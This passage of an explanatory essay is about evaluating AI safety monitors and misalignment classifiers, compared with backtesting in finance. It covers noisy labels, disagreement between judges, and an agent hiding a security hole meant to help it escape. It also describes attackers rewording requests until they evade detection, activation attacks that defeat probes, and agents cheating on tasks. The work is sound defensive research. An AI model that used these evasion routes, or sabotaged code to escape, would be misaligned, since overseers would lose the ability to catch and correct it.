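All these tests assume that the labels are right, and correcting for 50 designs would not fix wrong labels. If 5% of the 400 invented attacks were really harmless requests, a perfect monitor would appear to miss 20 attacks, and the winner leads the baseline by only 24.

Li and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether replies to users who pressed a model for agreement were unsafe. They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two general-purpose models agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.80, but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.24 and 0.28. For one set of 200 of these conversations, one label file has two positive cases and another has 66, because the files define the target differently. The researchers had planned to compare the labels with human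 judgements, but could not recover the completed human labels.

Intentional misalignment is harder still to label, because the label depends on why an AI agent acted. If an agent leaves a security hole in some code and writes in its reasoning that the hole will help it escape, the action is clearly misaligned. Without the sentence about escaping, the same code could be an honest mistake. A tester who tries to fool the classifier will remove such sentences first, so many of the resulting misses will be cases that even experts can't classify.

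In 2025, researchers built a classifier with Claude Sonnet 4 to detect intentional misalignment and tried it on about 3,000 ordinary transcripts. At a threshold that flagged roughly 1% of them, they reviewed 25 alarms and judged six correct, five wrong and 14 ambiguous. The classifier's precision was therefore between 24% and 80%, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases are counted as correct.

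A team can avoid some of this difficulty by defining harm through its consequences. A test environment can record whether an agent copied secret files or disabled a safeguard, whatever its reasons. If the team needs to detect intent, it should have several people label each case independently and report results for clear and ambiguous cases separately.

### Where the comparison with finance weakens

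The statistics of picking a winner are much the same in finance and monitoring, but monitors face some problems that traders mostly don't.

Attackers respond to a monitor, just as competitors can respond to a trading strategy and erode its profits, but an attacker can also keep rewording the same request until it gets through. The winning monitor in the invented example misses 24% of attacks. If each rewording had an independent 24% chance of escaping detection, an attacker with three attempts would succeed 56% of the time. The remedy is to have skilled testers attack the finished monitor and to report how many attempts they needed to get past it.

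Li and colleagues tried a more powerful attack that changed the activations directly. In all ten runs they attacked, the AUROC fell almost to zero, although six of the probes had already scored below chance on those examples before the attack. An outsider who can only type prompts can't change activations directly, so the result warns of the worst case rather than estimating ordinary risk.

Real attacks are also scarce. A backtest uses prices at which people actually traded, while many attack transcripts come from developers or language models imitating an attacker. The 2025 misalignment classifier caught up to 85% of some synthetic kinds of misbehaviour but, at the same threshold, only 7% of real cases in which agents had cheated on tasks. Three flagged transcripts determined that threshold, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. A team should save real incidents for the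 final test and report the results separately from those on synthetic attacks.

Monitor designs also differ in real skill more often than trading strategies do, which is why shrinkage and resampling suit them better than deflation.

Missed attacks and false alarms have no common unit, unlike a trader's gains and losses, which are both measured in money. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is an attack. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 76% catches 0.06 more attacks per 1,000 interactions. If the new monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, it also produces about one more false alarm per 1,000 interactions. The change is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. As with the Gemini probes, the remedy is to choose this ratio before the search and publish both error rates.

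Finally, a trader sees a profit or loss every day, but a company rarely learns which attacks its monitor missed. If the company trains its next monitor only on attacks that the current one caught, the training data will leave out the missed attacks, which are the examples it most needs. The share data in *What survives honest evaluation?* has a similar gap. It comes from a current list of companies, so it omits nearly all those that have left the stock market.

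Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic would reveal missed attacks, but it takes a lot of work. With one attack per 1,000 interactions and a 76% detection rate, only about one unflagged interaction in 4,100 is a missed attack, so reviewers would have to read about 41,000 to find ten. The company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from interactions that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can also insert known attacks into live traffic and check whether the monitor flags them, although this tests only the kinds of attack the company already knows about.
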